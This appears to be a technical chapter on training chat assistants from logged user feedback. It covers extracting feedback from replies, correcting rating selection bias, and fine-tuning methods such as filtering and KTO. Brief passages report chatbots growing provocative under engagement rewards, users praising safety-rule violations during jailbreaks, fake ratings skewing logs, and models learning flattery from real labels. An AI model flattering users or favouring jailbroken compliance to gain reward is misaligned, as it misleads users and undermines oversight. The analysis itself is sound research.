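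Pang and colleagues found that rewarding a chatbot whenever the user replied didn't improve it and made it more provocative. Rewarding long user replies produced the biggest improvement but also made the chatbot unfriendly more often, possibly because people write at length when someone antagonises them. Rewarding joy in the user's reply gave almost the same improvement and halved the share of controversial chatbot messages. The researchers caution that avoiding controversy can also mean avoiding serious subjects.

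BlenderBot was made for social conversation, where a longer chat is arguably better. In customer support, a good answer often ends the conversation, so rewarding the assistant when the user writes back would favour answers that leave the problem unsolved.

### Extracting feedback from follow-up messages

Suppose a user asks how to cancel a subscription, and the assistant explains how to do it on the website. The user replies, "No, I meant in the app. And will I get a refund?" A language model can turn this reply into feedback in four steps.

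1. *Find the reaction.* The model copies out the words that seem to respond to the answer.
2. *Decide whether they judge the answer.* "No, I meant in the app" does. The question about a refund is a new request, so the model leaves it out.
3. *Classify the judgment.* Don-Yehiya and colleagues use five categories: repeating or rephrasing the request, pointing out an error and supplying a correction, pointing out an error without a correction, asking for clarification, and praise. The example belongs to the second.
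4. *Attach it to the right turn.* The negative label goes to the answer about the website. The user's correction must stay out of the training input for that answer, because the assistant hadn't seen it when it answered.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a single prompt to have the model find and classify feedback. A program then discarded any result whose quoted words didn't appear in a user's message or whose category wasn't on the list. This check catches invented quotations but not misreadings. Matching feedback to an answer usually means choosing the answer just before the message, but Liu and colleagues note that users sometimes want to revise an earlier one. A user who writes "Your first version was better", for example, is praising one answer and criticising another.

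People agree fairly well on what counts as feedback. Two annotators in the 2024 study reached a kappa of 0.65, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. When both saw feedback, they chose the same category 79% of the time. Liu and colleagues had people label every user message after the first in 109 conversations. Those annotators reached a kappa of 0.70 on whether a message contained feedback and 0.60 on its exact category.

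The models did much worse. In the 2024 study, human annotators had marked 101 pieces of feedback. Mixtral, an open-weight model, returned 134, of which 58 were correct, and it put 38 of those in the right category. When the researchers left out the list of categories and just asked for passages that revealed the user's satisfaction, it returned 693, none of which matched the human annotations. Liu and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini with a better prompt. In their fully labelled conversations, 61% of the feedback it reported was real, but it found only 36% of the feedback those conversations contained.

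A stronger model can't fully solve this, because dissatisfied users often don't show it in writing. *Beyond Fluent Responses* (Saito, Numaya and colleagues, 2026) studied 824 messages from 107 ChatGPT conversations in which the users themselves had marked the answers that disappointed them. Of these messages, 17.8% followed such an answer. Models ranked the messages by how likely they were to follow a disappointing answer, and the rankings were scored with a measure close to average precision. Random ranking would score 17.8%. GPT-5.1 scored 26% from the user's message alone, and a small model trained for the task scored 33%.

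When GPT-5.1 was also given the assistant's answer, its score fell to about 20%, apparently because it misclassified topic changes as dissatisfaction. Some detectors improved when they compared the message with the user's previous one. For instance, "SHORTER" is more informative after a request for an Instagram bio than it is alone.

Feedback in replies is common, but most of it is negative. Applied to all of LMSYS-Chat-1M, the 2024 method produced about 174,000 examples, with about 15 negative examples for each positive one. Users have more reason to correct the assistant, which may get them a better answer, than to thank it. Liu and colleagues found that more than half of users' later messages contained feedback. They also found that many of the LMSYS users who praised an answer were trying to get the model to break its safety rules, and were encouraging it when it complied. Rewarding every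 praised answer would therefore reward some answers that break those rules.

### Whether this feedback improves a model

Don-Yehiya and colleagues trained models on about 8,400 answers that users had praised. A human judge preferred the trained version of Mistral-7B to the original in 77% of comparisons. But the original had never been trained to chat, so any chat data might have helped. With GPT-4 as the judge, the model trained on praised answers beat the original in 78% of comparisons, and one trained on randomly chosen chats beat it in 75%. Choosing praised answers evidently added little to the benefit of training on chats.

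Liu and colleagues tested complaints instead. They had GPT-4o-mini rewrite answers that users had criticised, either using the complaint or from scratch, and trained two smaller models on the rewrites. Using the complaint to rewrite answers from WildChat, a log of everyday ChatGPT use, raised Mistral-7B's score on the short questions of MT-Bench from 5.8 to 6.3, but lowered its score on the harder WildBench from 52 to 32. Rewriting randomly chosen answers from scratch worked best on WildBench for both models. Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests are already clear, and that a model trained to infer unstated wishes may follow clear instructions less closely.

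Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, responded that the feedback is useful and that automatic judges fail to detect its value. They took strong answers to 500 difficult prompts and had a model make four flawed versions of each, one for each type of error, by planting mistakes such as a reversed condition or a missing step. That model and a smaller one then tried to improve the 2,000 flawed answers, with or without simulated feedback explaining the fix. They also used 1,000 cases of real feedback from public conversations. A judge with access to the feedback checked whether each revision had addressed the problem.

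| Problems resolved | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors, larger model | 86% | 96% |
| Planted errors, smaller model | 49% | 81% |
| Real complaints, larger model | 70% | 89% |
| Real complaints, smaller model | 26% | 53% |

A judge then compared the two revisions without seeing the feedback. In cases where only the revision made with feedback had resolved a real complaint, the judge preferred that revision 34% of the time with the larger model and 54% with the smaller one. The judge seemed to favour polished style over corrected content, and was worse at recognising fixes that a model couldn't have made unaided.

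The results for planted errors are convincing, partly because human annotators largely agreed with the check for resolved problems (a kappa of 0.81). For real complaints, kappa was only 0.24. The check also favours feedback on real complaints, because a model that has read a complaint is more likely to address it, whether or not the answer improves overall. The larger model resolved 70% of the real complaints without seeing them, so "can not detect" is too strong for most of them.

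Biased judges may explain why Liu and colleagues found that rewrites using the complaint seldom beat rewrites from scratch. Bias doesn't readily explain the training results, because the same judge scored both benchmarks with the same instructions. A better explanation for those results may be that much feedback reflects what one person wants. In the 2026 study, a model classified only 48% of the real feedback as applying to everyone who asked the same question. If a user asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan, the feedback is useful in that conversation, but a model trained on it might start giving vegan recipes to everyone. The 2026 study filtered out such cases and tested only revisions of single answers, whereas Liu and colleagues trained models on unfiltered complaints.

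Hong and colleagues provide better evidence that user feedback contains information that models lack. They asked 26 models to predict whether users had liked or disliked an answer. The most accurate, Claude Opus 4.7, recognised 89% of the liked answers but only 62% of the disliked ones, and every model leaned towards predicting approval. A model that the researchers trained on about 17,000 rated answers recognised 82% of the liked answers and 72% of the disliked ones, so it had learned from the ratings to detect some dissatisfaction that stronger models missed.

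### Single ratings or comparisons

Researchers often assume that people judge more reliably when they compare two answers than when they score one. *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning* (Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler, 2018) tested this on German-to-English translations, after training on shoppers' star ratings of eBay translations had failed. Sixteen people scored 800 translations from 1 to 5, and fourteen others chose between the same translations in pairs. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement.

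The study reported agreement of 0.51 for five-point ratings and 0.39 for pairwise choices, but only among selected raters. Among all raters, agreement was 0.23 for ratings and 0.24 for choices. Adjusting for some people scoring more harshly than others raised the ratings figure to 0.28. The researchers then removed people who contradicted themselves when they saw the same item twice, which left eight raters in one group and five in the other. When they removed the most disputed translations instead, pairwise choices came out slightly ahead, by 0.35 to 0.32. The study therefore shows that ratings are easier to clean up, since an analyst can correct for a harsh rater's scale but a choice between two translations has no scale to correct. It doesn't show that ratings are more reliable in general.

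Later work on assistants hasn't settled whether single ratings or comparisons work better. In *Peering Through Preferences* (2023), annotators scored answers from 1 to 7, first singly and then side by side, and the two methods implied inconsistent preferences in 58% of 500 comparisons. People may notice different qualities when they can see an alternative. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025), which concerns language models as judges, warns that single scores can miss subtle differences, while comparisons are more prone to bias towards longer answers or answers in a particular position. The clearest recent result in favour of comparisons, in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), comes from five experts judging paintings.

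An operator with an existing log usually has to rely on single ratings. The 2018 study still suggests adjusting for each user's rating habits where the log identifies users who have rated many answers. A thumbs-down from someone who dislikes everything should count less than one from someone who rarely complains.

### Rating the whole answer or its parts

If a ten-step answer has one wrong step, a thumbs-down penalises all ten. Researchers working on systems that turn questions into database queries have instead tried giving each part of the output, or even each token, its own reward. Training can then discourage the wrong step without penalising the others.

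In *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, Frik, Bernd and colleagues point out that a simple vote doesn't show which aspect of an answer the user was reacting to. They cite an experiment in which feedback on particular parts of a system worked better than feedback on its overall output. Combining several kinds of feedback worked best. The 2026 study by Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested how much detail matters. Its smaller model fixed 49% of planted errors without feedback, 60% when told only that something was wrong, 66% when told what was wrong, and 81% when told how to fix it. A bare thumbs-down therefore produced about a third of the improvement that a full correction did.

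Detailed feedback takes more effort than a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and most users don't give even that. Marking passages also fails when the answer leaves something out, because there is no text to mark. BlenderBot's designers compromised by asking for a thumbs-up or thumbs-down first and offering a short list of reasons only after a thumbs-down. An operator can get further detail from follow-up messages, where users like the one cancelling a subscription explain what was wrong because they still want a proper answer.

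## Correcting for who gives feedback

The users who rate answers are not a random sample of those who read them, which creates *feedback selection bias*. This is separate from the bias caused by the old model choosing every answer, so an operator can remove one and still have the other.

Suppose the support assistant randomly gives 10,000 users a short answer and 10,000 a long one. As before, short answers satisfy 60% of users and long ones 80%. Both styles appear equally often, so importance weighting has no imbalance to correct. The table shows the resulting feedback when 2% of satisfied users press thumbs-up, for two sets of thumbs-down rates among dissatisfied users.

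| | Short answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up, from 2% of satisfied users | 120 | 160 |
| Case 1: thumbs-down, from 6% of dissatisfied users | 240 | 120 |
| Apparent approval in case 1 | 33% | 57% |
| Case 2: thumbs-down, from 4% (short) and 15% (long) of dissatisfied users | 160 | 300 |
| Apparent approval in case 2 | 43% | 35% |

In case 1 the ratings are too low for both styles but rank them correctly. In case 2 the ratings reverse the order, perhaps because a useless long answer wastes more of the reader's time. A model trained on the case 2 ratings would learn to avoid the style users prefer.

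A short formula shows when the order survives. Write the odds of approval as satisfied users divided by dissatisfied ones, which gives 1.5 for short answers and 4 for long ones. Then

apparent odds = true odds × (rating rate of satisfied users / rating rate of dissatisfied users).

If that last ratio, dissatisfied users' extra readiness to rate, is the same for both styles, the better style still looks better. The order reverses when the ratio for long answers is more than 4/1.5, or about 2.7, times the ratio for short ones. In case 2, it is 3.75 times as large.

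### Missing at random and not at random

Statisticians treat the absent ratings as missing data. Let Y be 1 if the answer satisfied the user and 0 if not, let R be 1 if the user rated it, and let X stand for whatever the operator recorded about every request, such as its topic and the style of the answer. Ratings are *missing at random* if

P(R = 1 | Y, X) = P(R = 1 | X),

which means that among requests with the same recorded details, satisfied and dissatisfied users are equally likely to rate. The term is slightly misleading, because the rating rate can still vary with X. Programmers might rate ten times as often as other users, for example. Ratings are *missing not at random* if satisfaction affects the chance of a rating even after the analyst accounts for X, as when annoyed programmers rate more often than contented ones. Ratings alone can't settle which case applies, because that would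 require knowing how satisfied the silent users were.

In two published studies, users gave feedback on very few of an assistant's outputs. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, found thumbs ratings on 0.6% of turns with an internal coding assistant at Google. *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools* (2026) puts the rate at less than 2% of reports for Asta, a research assistant.

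The direction of the bias is harder to establish. Google's developers were far more often negative than positive in their follow-up messages, at about 7% against 1%. But about 80% of the 564,000 rated Claude interactions that Sharma and colleagues analysed had a thumbs-up. The true satisfaction rate would be 92% if dissatisfied users were three times as likely to rate as satisfied ones, and 57% if the reverse were true. The share of thumbs-ups rose from 73% in December 2024 to 84% in October 2025, which could be due to better models or a change in who rates and what they choose to rate.

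### Weighting by user or topic

One correction gives more weight to ratings from people who seldom rate. Yu, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *USM*, describe how TikTok does this with surveys that appear between videos. A model predicts the chance that a user will submit a survey, and each response gets a weight of 1 divided by that chance. The number of surveys a user has submitted before is one of the model's most important inputs. An assistant's operator could weight thumbs ratings the same way.

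This weighting works if ratings are missing at random given the model's inputs. TikTok's inputs describe the user and the video, and can't include how the user felt about it. In case 1 above, users rate 3.6% of short answers and 2.8% of long ones. Within each style, weighting by those rates multiplies thumbs-ups and thumbs-downs by the same number, so apparent approval stays at 33% for short answers and 57% for long ones. After TikTok launched the survey system, users' reports fell by 1.75% and dislikes by 2.57%, but those figures don't isolate the effect of the weighting from the rest of the system.

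The same problem affects signals such as copying. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) points out that users often copy a satisfying factual answer but rarely copy anything from an open-ended chat, even when they enjoy it. Training that treats every uncopied response as a failure would therefore penalize the model for good conversation.

Another correction reweights ratings by topic, which survey statisticians call *post-stratification*. Suppose coding makes up 20% of requests but half of all ratings, and raters approve of 50% of coding answers and 80% of the rest. The unweighted average is 65%. Weighting each topic by its share of requests gives 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 80% = 74%. This again assumes that ratings are missing at random, but now within each topic.

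Many topics have only a handful of ratings. A *hierarchical Bayesian* model estimates all topics together and pulls the poorly measured ones towards the overall average, so a topic with three thumbs-downs and no thumbs-ups gets a low estimate above 0%. This reduces chance error, but it assumes that topics resemble one another and doesn't correct for annoyed users rating more often within every topic.

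### A 2026 test on simulated ratings

Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, tested these corrections on a dataset where the true quality of every answer was known. They took 5,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a public collection with four answers to each prompt and a GPT-4 score for each answer. They counted an answer as good if it scored at least 7 out of 10, and 62.5% did. A program grouped the prompts into 18 topics and set aside the 49% that fitted none of them.

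The researchers then simulated the ratings. In each topic, users rated good answers with a probability between 2% and 12%. They rated bad answers more often, by a factor that varied from topic to topic up to a set maximum. Every rating was truthful. The table gives each method's error, in percentage points, in estimating the overall share of good answers.

| Method | Maximum factor 1 | 3 | 10 | 30 |
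|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average of the ratings | 2.5 | 18.0 | 36.3 | 43.0 |
| Weighting by each topic's rating rate | 0.2 | 11.8 | 24.6 | 31.2 |
| Hierarchical model, one rating rate per topic | 0.8 | 13.0 | 26.1 | 32.8 |
| Separate rates for good and bad answers, shared by all topics | 9.8 | 26.7 | 22.2 | 16.4 |
| Separate rates in each topic, weak assumptions about them | 10.9 | 24.1 | 33.0 | 35.9 |
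| Separate rates in each topic, typical values assumed | 12.5 | 4.4 | 7.7 | 12.9 |
| A single quality and pair of rates for the whole log | 8.8 | 16.6 | 25.1 | 31.4 |

With a maximum factor of 1, answer quality doesn't affect whether users rate an answer within a topic, and the simple topic correction is almost exact. Weighting by a topic's rating rate gives the same result as reweighting by its share of requests. When users rate bad answers more often, the topic correction removes only about a third of the plain average's error. The hierarchical model is also overconfident. In 50 simulations with a maximum factor of 10, its 95% intervals were typically about 6 points wide and never contained the true value.

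The correction therefore depends mostly on the assumption that, within a topic, whether users rate a response is unrelated to its quality, which is doubtful for real users. Morandi and Viswanathan themselves give the example of password resets, where frustrated users may rate more readily than satisfied ones. They suggest checking whether the estimate moves when topics are split more finely. A shift would be a warning, but a stable estimate is only weak evidence that the assumption holds. If dissatisfied users rate three times as often as satisfied ones in every subtopic, and the true approval rate is 60% in each, the estimate stays at 33% however finely the topics are split.

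Statistical tests of fit don't help much either, because the hierarchical model predicted the observed ratings almost as well as the most accurate method did. The reason is that each topic supplies two facts and has three unknowns:

share of answers with a thumbs-up = quality × rating rate of satisfied users

share of answers with a thumbs-down = (1 − quality) × rating rate of dissatisfied users.

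For short answers in case 1, the shares are 1.2% and 2.4%. A quality of 60% fits if the rating rates are 2% and 6%. A quality of 33% fits equally well if both rates are 3.6%, and so does a quality of 90% if the rates are 1.3% and 24%.

To fill in the missing information, the most accurate method assumed that satisfied users rate about 7% of the time and dissatisfied users about 2.5 times as often, with a wide margin around both figures. Its 95% intervals contained the true value in all 50 simulations, but they were typically 40 percentage points wide. The main interval ran from 38% to 72%, which is too wide to tell a poor product from a decent one.

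The assumed values also suited the simulation because the researchers had calibrated them to it; the simulator's rating rates for good answers averaged exactly 7%. For a real product, they propose estimating the values from the operator's own counts by assuming that half of all answers are good, but the resulting values then imply that same 50%. Applied to Claude's ratings, which have about four thumbs-ups for every thumbs-down, this method would imply that dissatisfied users rate a quarter as often as satisfied ones and that quality is near 50%. The default factor of 2.5 would put quality near 91%. Morandi and Viswanathan argue that the wide margins absorb such errors. The margins do reflect the uncertainty, but an operator can't use them to determine which figure is right.

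The study shows convincingly how the simpler corrections fail, but it is less convincing about how well the best one would work in practice. Between 7% and 22% of the simulated answers had ratings, a far higher share than at Google. The excluded prompts were the unusual ones, on which an assistant may do worst. The topics also grouped requests and ignored differences between answers, so the method estimates how good the assistant is overall but doesn't show whether short or long answers are better, which is the information needed for training.

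### Bounds and a second measurement

An analyst can calculate the lowest and highest possible approval rates without assuming anything about the missing ratings. *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong, 2026) describes the method, which treats all missing ratings first as the lowest possible score and then as the highest. For short answers in case 1, 96.4% of users gave no rating, so true approval lies between 1.2% and 97.6%.

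Mild assumptions narrow such bounds. If dissatisfied users are between one and six times as likely to rate as satisfied ones, approval lies between 33% and 75% for short answers and between 57% and 89% for long ones. The ranges overlap, so the analyst can't rank the styles without also assuming that this ratio is similar for both. Guo, Kong and Liu (2025), in *Mitigating the Participation Bias by Balancing Extreme Ratings*, need to know only the lowest probability that any user leaves a rating, and choose the estimate with the smallest worst-case error. In chat that probability may be well below 1%, and a value that low rules out very few possible approval rates.

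Chen and colleagues narrow the bounds further by having a language model read every conversation, rated or not, and answer a question such as whether the assistant solved the problem. The model doesn't need to be accurate. Suppose it answers yes for 90% of the short answers with a thumbs-up, 30% of those with a thumbs-down, and 66% of all short answers. If q is the true approval rate, then

0.90 × q + 0.30 × (1 − q) = 0.66,

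so q is 60%, the correct figure. With 360 ratings, the chance error would be about 3 or 4 points.

This calculation assumes that, among equally satisfied users, the model's answer is unrelated to whether the user rated. Chen and colleagues call a measurement that meets this condition a *weak shadow variable*. The assumption would fail if dissatisfied users were more likely to rate when their problem remained unsolved. The model might then answer yes for only 10% of the conversations with a thumbs-down, and the same calculation would give 70%. Chen and colleagues let the analyst state how far the assumption might be wrong and widen the interval to match.

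They tested the method on 3,300 customer-service conversations from the retailer JD.com, which annotators had rated from 1 to 5. They used language models playing different customers to simulate who would leave a rating. The intervals averaged 0.23 points wide, compared with 2.05 without the extra measurement, and their midpoints were off by 0.06 on average. Impersonal, factual questions worked best. Asking a model to imitate the particular customer tended to bring in personality traits that also affect who leaves a rating.

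A width of 2.05 on a scale that spans 4 points means about half the ratings were missing. A chat log is missing 98% or more of its ratings, so errors in the assumption would matter much more. The simulated customers may also have been more orderly than real ones. Even so, this method is more promising than topic weighting, because it allows satisfaction to affect who leaves a rating, and it also uses the conversations of users who left none.

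### Asking a random sample of users

The most dependable correction is to choose users at random and ask them whether the answer helped. This isn't exploration, because they see the answer they would have seen anyway. If 400 users replied for each answer style, the standard errors would be about 2.4 percentage points for short answers and 2 for long ones, small enough to detect a 20-point difference.

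Some people will ignore the question, so the replies can still be biased, as TikTok found. But a higher response rate limits how large the bias can be. If half of those asked reply and 60% of them approve, the worst-case bounds are 30% and 80%, compared with 1.2% and 97.6% from the thumbs alone. The survey should also ask for an overall judgment, so that it doesn't have to be inferred from comments. *Integrating Multi-Label Classification and Generative AI for Scalable Analysis of User Feedback* (2026) examined two product surveys in which many people who gave high ratings also left negative comments, probably because they wanted a particular problem fixed.

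A survey can also supply the third fact missing from the ratings. If 60% of surveyed users approve of short answers, the thumbs in case 1 imply that 2% of satisfied users and 6% of dissatisfied users leave ratings. The operator can use those rates to correct the much larger log, but should estimate them separately for each style because they can differ between styles, as in case 2. The rates are also likely to change when the interface does. Tahaei's team found that the feedback tools of 32 AI products differed in button placement, wording and the form of feedback, so a rate estimated for one product may not apply to another.

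To train on a survey reply, a developer must store it with the answer it rates. Anthropic asks users of its coding tool, Claude Code, how a session is going and stores only the rating, not the transcript. These ratings can show whether satisfaction is rising or falling, but a model can't learn from them which answers were good.

### Other filters on the log

Some users are missing from the log, and weighting can't correct for a group with no data. Under Anthropic's consumer terms, ordinary chats are used for training only if the user allows it, and business products have separate terms. The company's research survey tool, Anthropic Interviewer, also runs on consumer plans, so it can't supply the missing business feedback. If business users want shorter answers than consumers do, the operator has to learn this another way, for instance by asking some business customers for permission to study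 a sample.

Deletion rules remove more data. Anthropic's *Data policies* gives a standard retention period of 30 days for business accounts and for consumers who refuse training, but the company may keep conversations that users rated for five years. For some users, only their rated conversations remain after a month. Topic weights and shadow variables both depend on the unrated conversations, so an operator has to count and measure those before deleting them, as far as its terms permit.

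Heavy users have a disproportionate influence on the remaining data. Someone who sends 500 messages contributes 100 times as many rows as someone who sends five. Dividing each row's weight by the number of rows from that user gives every user the same total weight, which is appropriate if the aim is to serve the typical person rather than the typical request. Nam and colleagues excluded Google developers who had made ten or fewer requests, a cut-off close to the median, so their figures describe roughly the more active half. Developers whose early messages were more negative were also slightly less likely to return (a correlation of 0.15), so a log may lose the most dissatisfied users over time.

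When few users rate answers, the log is also easy to manipulate. In case 1, 100 fake thumbs-ups, one for every 100 users who saw a short answer, would raise the apparent approval of short answers from 33% to 48%. Weighting can make this worse, because a new account with no history of rating may get a large weight. Morandi and Viswanathan assume honest feedback and leave coordinated attacks to future work.

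Guo and colleagues describe two kinds of defence used in other rating systems. One gives less weight to people whose ratings differ from the consensus on the same item, and the other looks for groups who promote or attack the same target. Both need several people to rate the same thing, but usually only one person sees a given chat answer. An operator would have to compare ratings across similar answers, which risks discounting honest users with unusual needs. Capping each account's votes and total weight is simpler, but the operator must apply the cap before removing user IDs from the log.

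## Fine-tuning on logged answers and user corrections

The simplest way to learn from the feedback log is to train the model on only the answers users liked, as if those answers were correct. This *filtering* is ordinary supervised fine-tuning on a smaller dataset, so it needs no propensities or special software. It often raises test scores, but scores can rise for reasons unrelated to the feedback. The hard part of judging filtering and related methods is therefore finding out what caused a gain.

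### Filtering and weighting

Filtering changes the model only slightly. In the support example, it raises the share of long answers from 5% to 6.6%, as Aouali's simplest objective does, and raises approval from 61.0% to 61.3%.

Filtering also ignores degrees of approval. With star ratings, the operator has to pick a cut-off, and every answer above it counts equally. Mukherjee, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Clarify by Reinforcement Learning Through Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning*, remove the cut-off by maximising

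J(π) = the average over the log of r × log π(y | x),

where r is a reward of 0 or more. An answer with a reward of 0.9 pulls on the model three times as hard as one with 0.3. If every reward is either 0 or 1, the rows with 0 drop out and the objective becomes filtering, so an operator who has only thumbs gains nothing from the change.

The objective comes from importance weighting. The new model's true value is the average of r × u over the log, where u is the new model's probability for the logged answer divided by the old model's. For any positive u, u is at least 1 + log u. Replacing u with 1 + log u therefore gives a lower bound on the true value, and J is the only part of the bound that training can change. The bound equals the true value when the new model is the same as the old one. So, given enough data, any model that scores higher on J than the old model also has a higher true value.

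That guarantee weakens as the new model diverges from the old one. If an answer becomes twice as likely, the formula gives 1.69 instead of 2. The gap can be very large for long answers, because this is the same approximation that underlies per-token weights. The damping keeps training stable but also keeps the new model close to the old one.

Mukherjee and colleagues tested this on conversations in which Llama-3.1-8B worked on a question over three turns. The reward was GPT-4o's overall score for the result, not user feedback. The comparison with filtering was mixed. When the model had to write out its reasoning, weighting reached 71% accuracy on MMLU, a multi-subject exam, against 60% for training on the highest-scoring conversations. Without written reasoning the figures were 69% and 68%, and filtering scored slightly higher on a set of school science questions. On a database-query task,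 weighting raised accuracy from 20% to 65%, but the reward fell from 5.7 to 4.9 out of 10.

The second method collects several answers to the same question, subtracts their average reward from each reward, and divides by the standard deviation. Rewards of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2 become 0.95, 0.09 and −1.04, so training now discourages the worst answer. This version was the most accurate in 7 of 12 experiments. But user logs usually hold only one answer to each request, so there is no group of rewards to average. With negative rewards, the objective also keeps improving as a disliked answer becomes less likely, even long after the model has stopped giving it, because the logarithm of a probability can fall without limit.

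### Learning from thumbs-down with KTO

An operator who wants to train on the thumbs-down rows needs an objective that at some point stops lowering the probability of those answers. One such objective is Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (*KTO*, Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024), which is based on the psychological theory that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. It needs only a label of good or bad on each answer, while the more common direct preference optimization (DPO) needs two answers to the same request and a choice between them.

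KTO starts from a frozen copy of the model, made before training. For each logged answer, let

h = log (current model's probability for the answer / frozen copy's probability).

The *reference point*, z₀, is the average of h over the answers that the current model would itself give. This average is the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one model has moved from another. Computing it exactly would require fresh answers to every request, so the usual software estimates it within each mini-batch by pairing requests with answers to other requests. As *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out the method, the losses to minimise are

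liked answer: λ_D × (1 − σ(β(h − z₀)))

disliked answer: λ_U × (1 − σ(β(z₀ − h))),

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, β controls how quickly it levels off, and the two λs are weights for the two labels. Because of the reference point, a liked answer counts as a gain only if its probability has risen by more than is typical of the model's own answers.

Because the curve levels off, training doesn't keep pushing down the probability of a disliked answer with the same force. The push is strongest when h equals z₀ and about a fourteenth as strong when β(h − z₀) has fallen to −4. But the curve is flat at both ends, so training also does little to raise the probability of a liked answer once it has dropped a long way.

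The weights λ_D and λ_U determine which answers count as good. If a share a of a style's ratings are positive, training favours that style when λ_D × a is greater than λ_U × (1 − a). With equal weights, the break-even point is 50%, and the support assistant's short and long answers both count as good. Giving all the likes together the same weight as all the dislikes moves the break-even point to the log's average approval, 61%. Training then favours long answers and slightly discourages short ones. But if dissatisfied readers of long answers rate so often that long answers get lower approval than short ones, the same balancing makes KTO discourage long answers even though they are better.

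Ethayarajh and colleagues split preference pairs into separate good and bad examples and used KTO to train models with 1 billion to 30 billion parameters on them. KTO matched or beat DPO, and could still match it with up to 90% fewer good examples, which is encouraging for logs in which complaints far outnumber praise. However, the labels came from preference datasets, not from users of a deployed product. Liu and colleagues found that promoting praised answers and suppressing criticised ones could make a model worse when the feedback was extracted from real conversations.

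### The eBay experiment

An experiment at eBay shows how a gain from filtering can mislead. The company translated English product titles into Spanish. Shoppers who moved the cursor over a title saw the original and could rate the translation from one to five stars. *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?* (Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues, 2018) used 69,412 titles rated this way, more than half of them with five stars.

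To check the ratings, the researchers first had three bilingual experts rate 1,000 of the titles again. The experts' average ratings showed no correlation with the shoppers' ratings (−0.05). The experts also hardly agreed with each other (a kappa of 0.12), so the task itself may be partly to blame. Product titles are strings of keywords, which makes it hard to say what a four-star translation looks like. Three other experts reviewed 2,000 of the shoppers' ratings and agreed with 42% of them, mostly the high ones. One title for bean seeds got one star from shoppers and 4.66 from the experts. The researchers suspected that some people were rating the picture, the product or the purchase.

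Next they trained a translation model on the log. The model had already been trained on 2.7 million sentence pairs from sources such as parliamentary debates and film subtitles, but not on product titles. The table gives its BLEU score on a test set of titles.

| Training | BLEU |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 28.38 |
| All logged titles, with star ratings as rewards | 28.19 |
| The same, with randomised ratings | 28.19 |
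| Five-star translations only | 34.35 |
| A random selection of the same size | 34.16 |
| All logged translations, ignoring the ratings | 34.47 |

The second and third rows are for training with an objective designed for deterministic logs, with reweighting inside each mini-batch. The last three rows are for training on the logged translations as if they were correct.

Fine-tuning on only the five-star translations gained 5.97 points, and fine-tuning on a random selection gained 5.78, a difference that was not statistically significant. Keeping the badly rated translations as well gave the highest score. The gains came from seeing examples of product titles in Spanish, which any of the production system's translations could supply. An operator who fine-tunes a deployed assistant on its own answers can't count on a similar gain, because the assistant already writes in the style of those answers.

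Feedback from shoppers' searches did help. When a shopper searched in Spanish, eBay translated the query into English, found matching products and showed their titles in Spanish. Kreutzer and colleagues collected 164,065 titles that shoppers had clicked on, each with the original query. They rewarded the translation model for each word in its output that matched the query. If a shopper typed "candado" (lock) and clicked on a title that used "cerradura", another word for lock, the model would be rewarded for using "candado". They combined this with ordinary training on the logged titles, because a model trained only on matches would learn to write nothing but query words.

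Filtering again made almost no difference. Training on titles that contained every query word gave a BLEU score of 34.17, compared with 34.13 for a random selection. The word-by-word reward gave a slightly higher score of 34.52, compared with 34.39 for training on all the clicked titles without it. It had a larger effect on the match with queries, which rose from 63.2% to 68.1%, above the 65.3% of eBay's production system, but this match is what the reward measured. Still, a query contains the word the shopper would have used, which makes it more informative than a star rating that only records whether something was good or bad.

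### Testing against shuffled feedback

Every experiment of this kind needs a control in which the feedback carries no information. For filtering, the control is a model trained on a random selection of answers of the same size. For methods that use a label on every row, the control is a model trained on all the answers with their labels shuffled, which keeps the text, the number of likes and the amount of training the same. The difference between the results with real and shuffled labels is the contribution of the feedback. In the support example, filtering on shuffled labels leaves the share of long answers at 5%, and filtering on real labels raises it to 6.6%.

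Shuffling within each topic makes the test stricter. If users praise coding answers more often than others, a file of liked answers contains extra code, and a model may improve at programming just from seeing more of it. Shuffling within topics avoids attributing that improvement to the feedback, as shuffling across the whole log would. The operator should also train both versions several times, since the true difference may be no larger than the variation between training runs.

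Few published gains have been tested against a control such as shuffled labels or randomly chosen chats, and some shrink when they are. In a 2024 study by Don-Yehiya and colleagues, training on randomly chosen chats worked almost as well as training on answers that users had praised. Passing such a test doesn't prove that the new model is better. If users reliably reward flattery, a model trained on their real labels will differ from one trained on shuffled labels because it flatters more.

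### Revising answers with the user's complaint

Complaints in a chat log, like eBay's search queries, often state what the user wanted. The simplest way to use them is to keep the logged answer as the training target and add the feedback to the model's input. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to reproduce each logged answer from the request and the written feedback the answer received. After training, the operator gives the model a request along with the feedback it wants the answer to receive, for instance that the code is correct and efficient.

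If the only feedback is a thumbs-up, this method is equivalent to filtering. Luo and colleagues hope that models can learn more from written comments. For example, a model that has seen some code described as correct but slow, and other code as fast but faulty, might write code that is both correct and fast. In their pilot experiments, the method matched or beat filtering by score.

Most other methods have a model write a better answer. For the user who wanted to cancel a subscription in the app, the model reads the whole exchange and writes instructions for cancelling there. The operator then trains the assistant on the original request and the revision, or uses DPO with the revision as the preferred answer and the logged answer as the rejected one. DPO makes the revision more likely relative to the logged answer.

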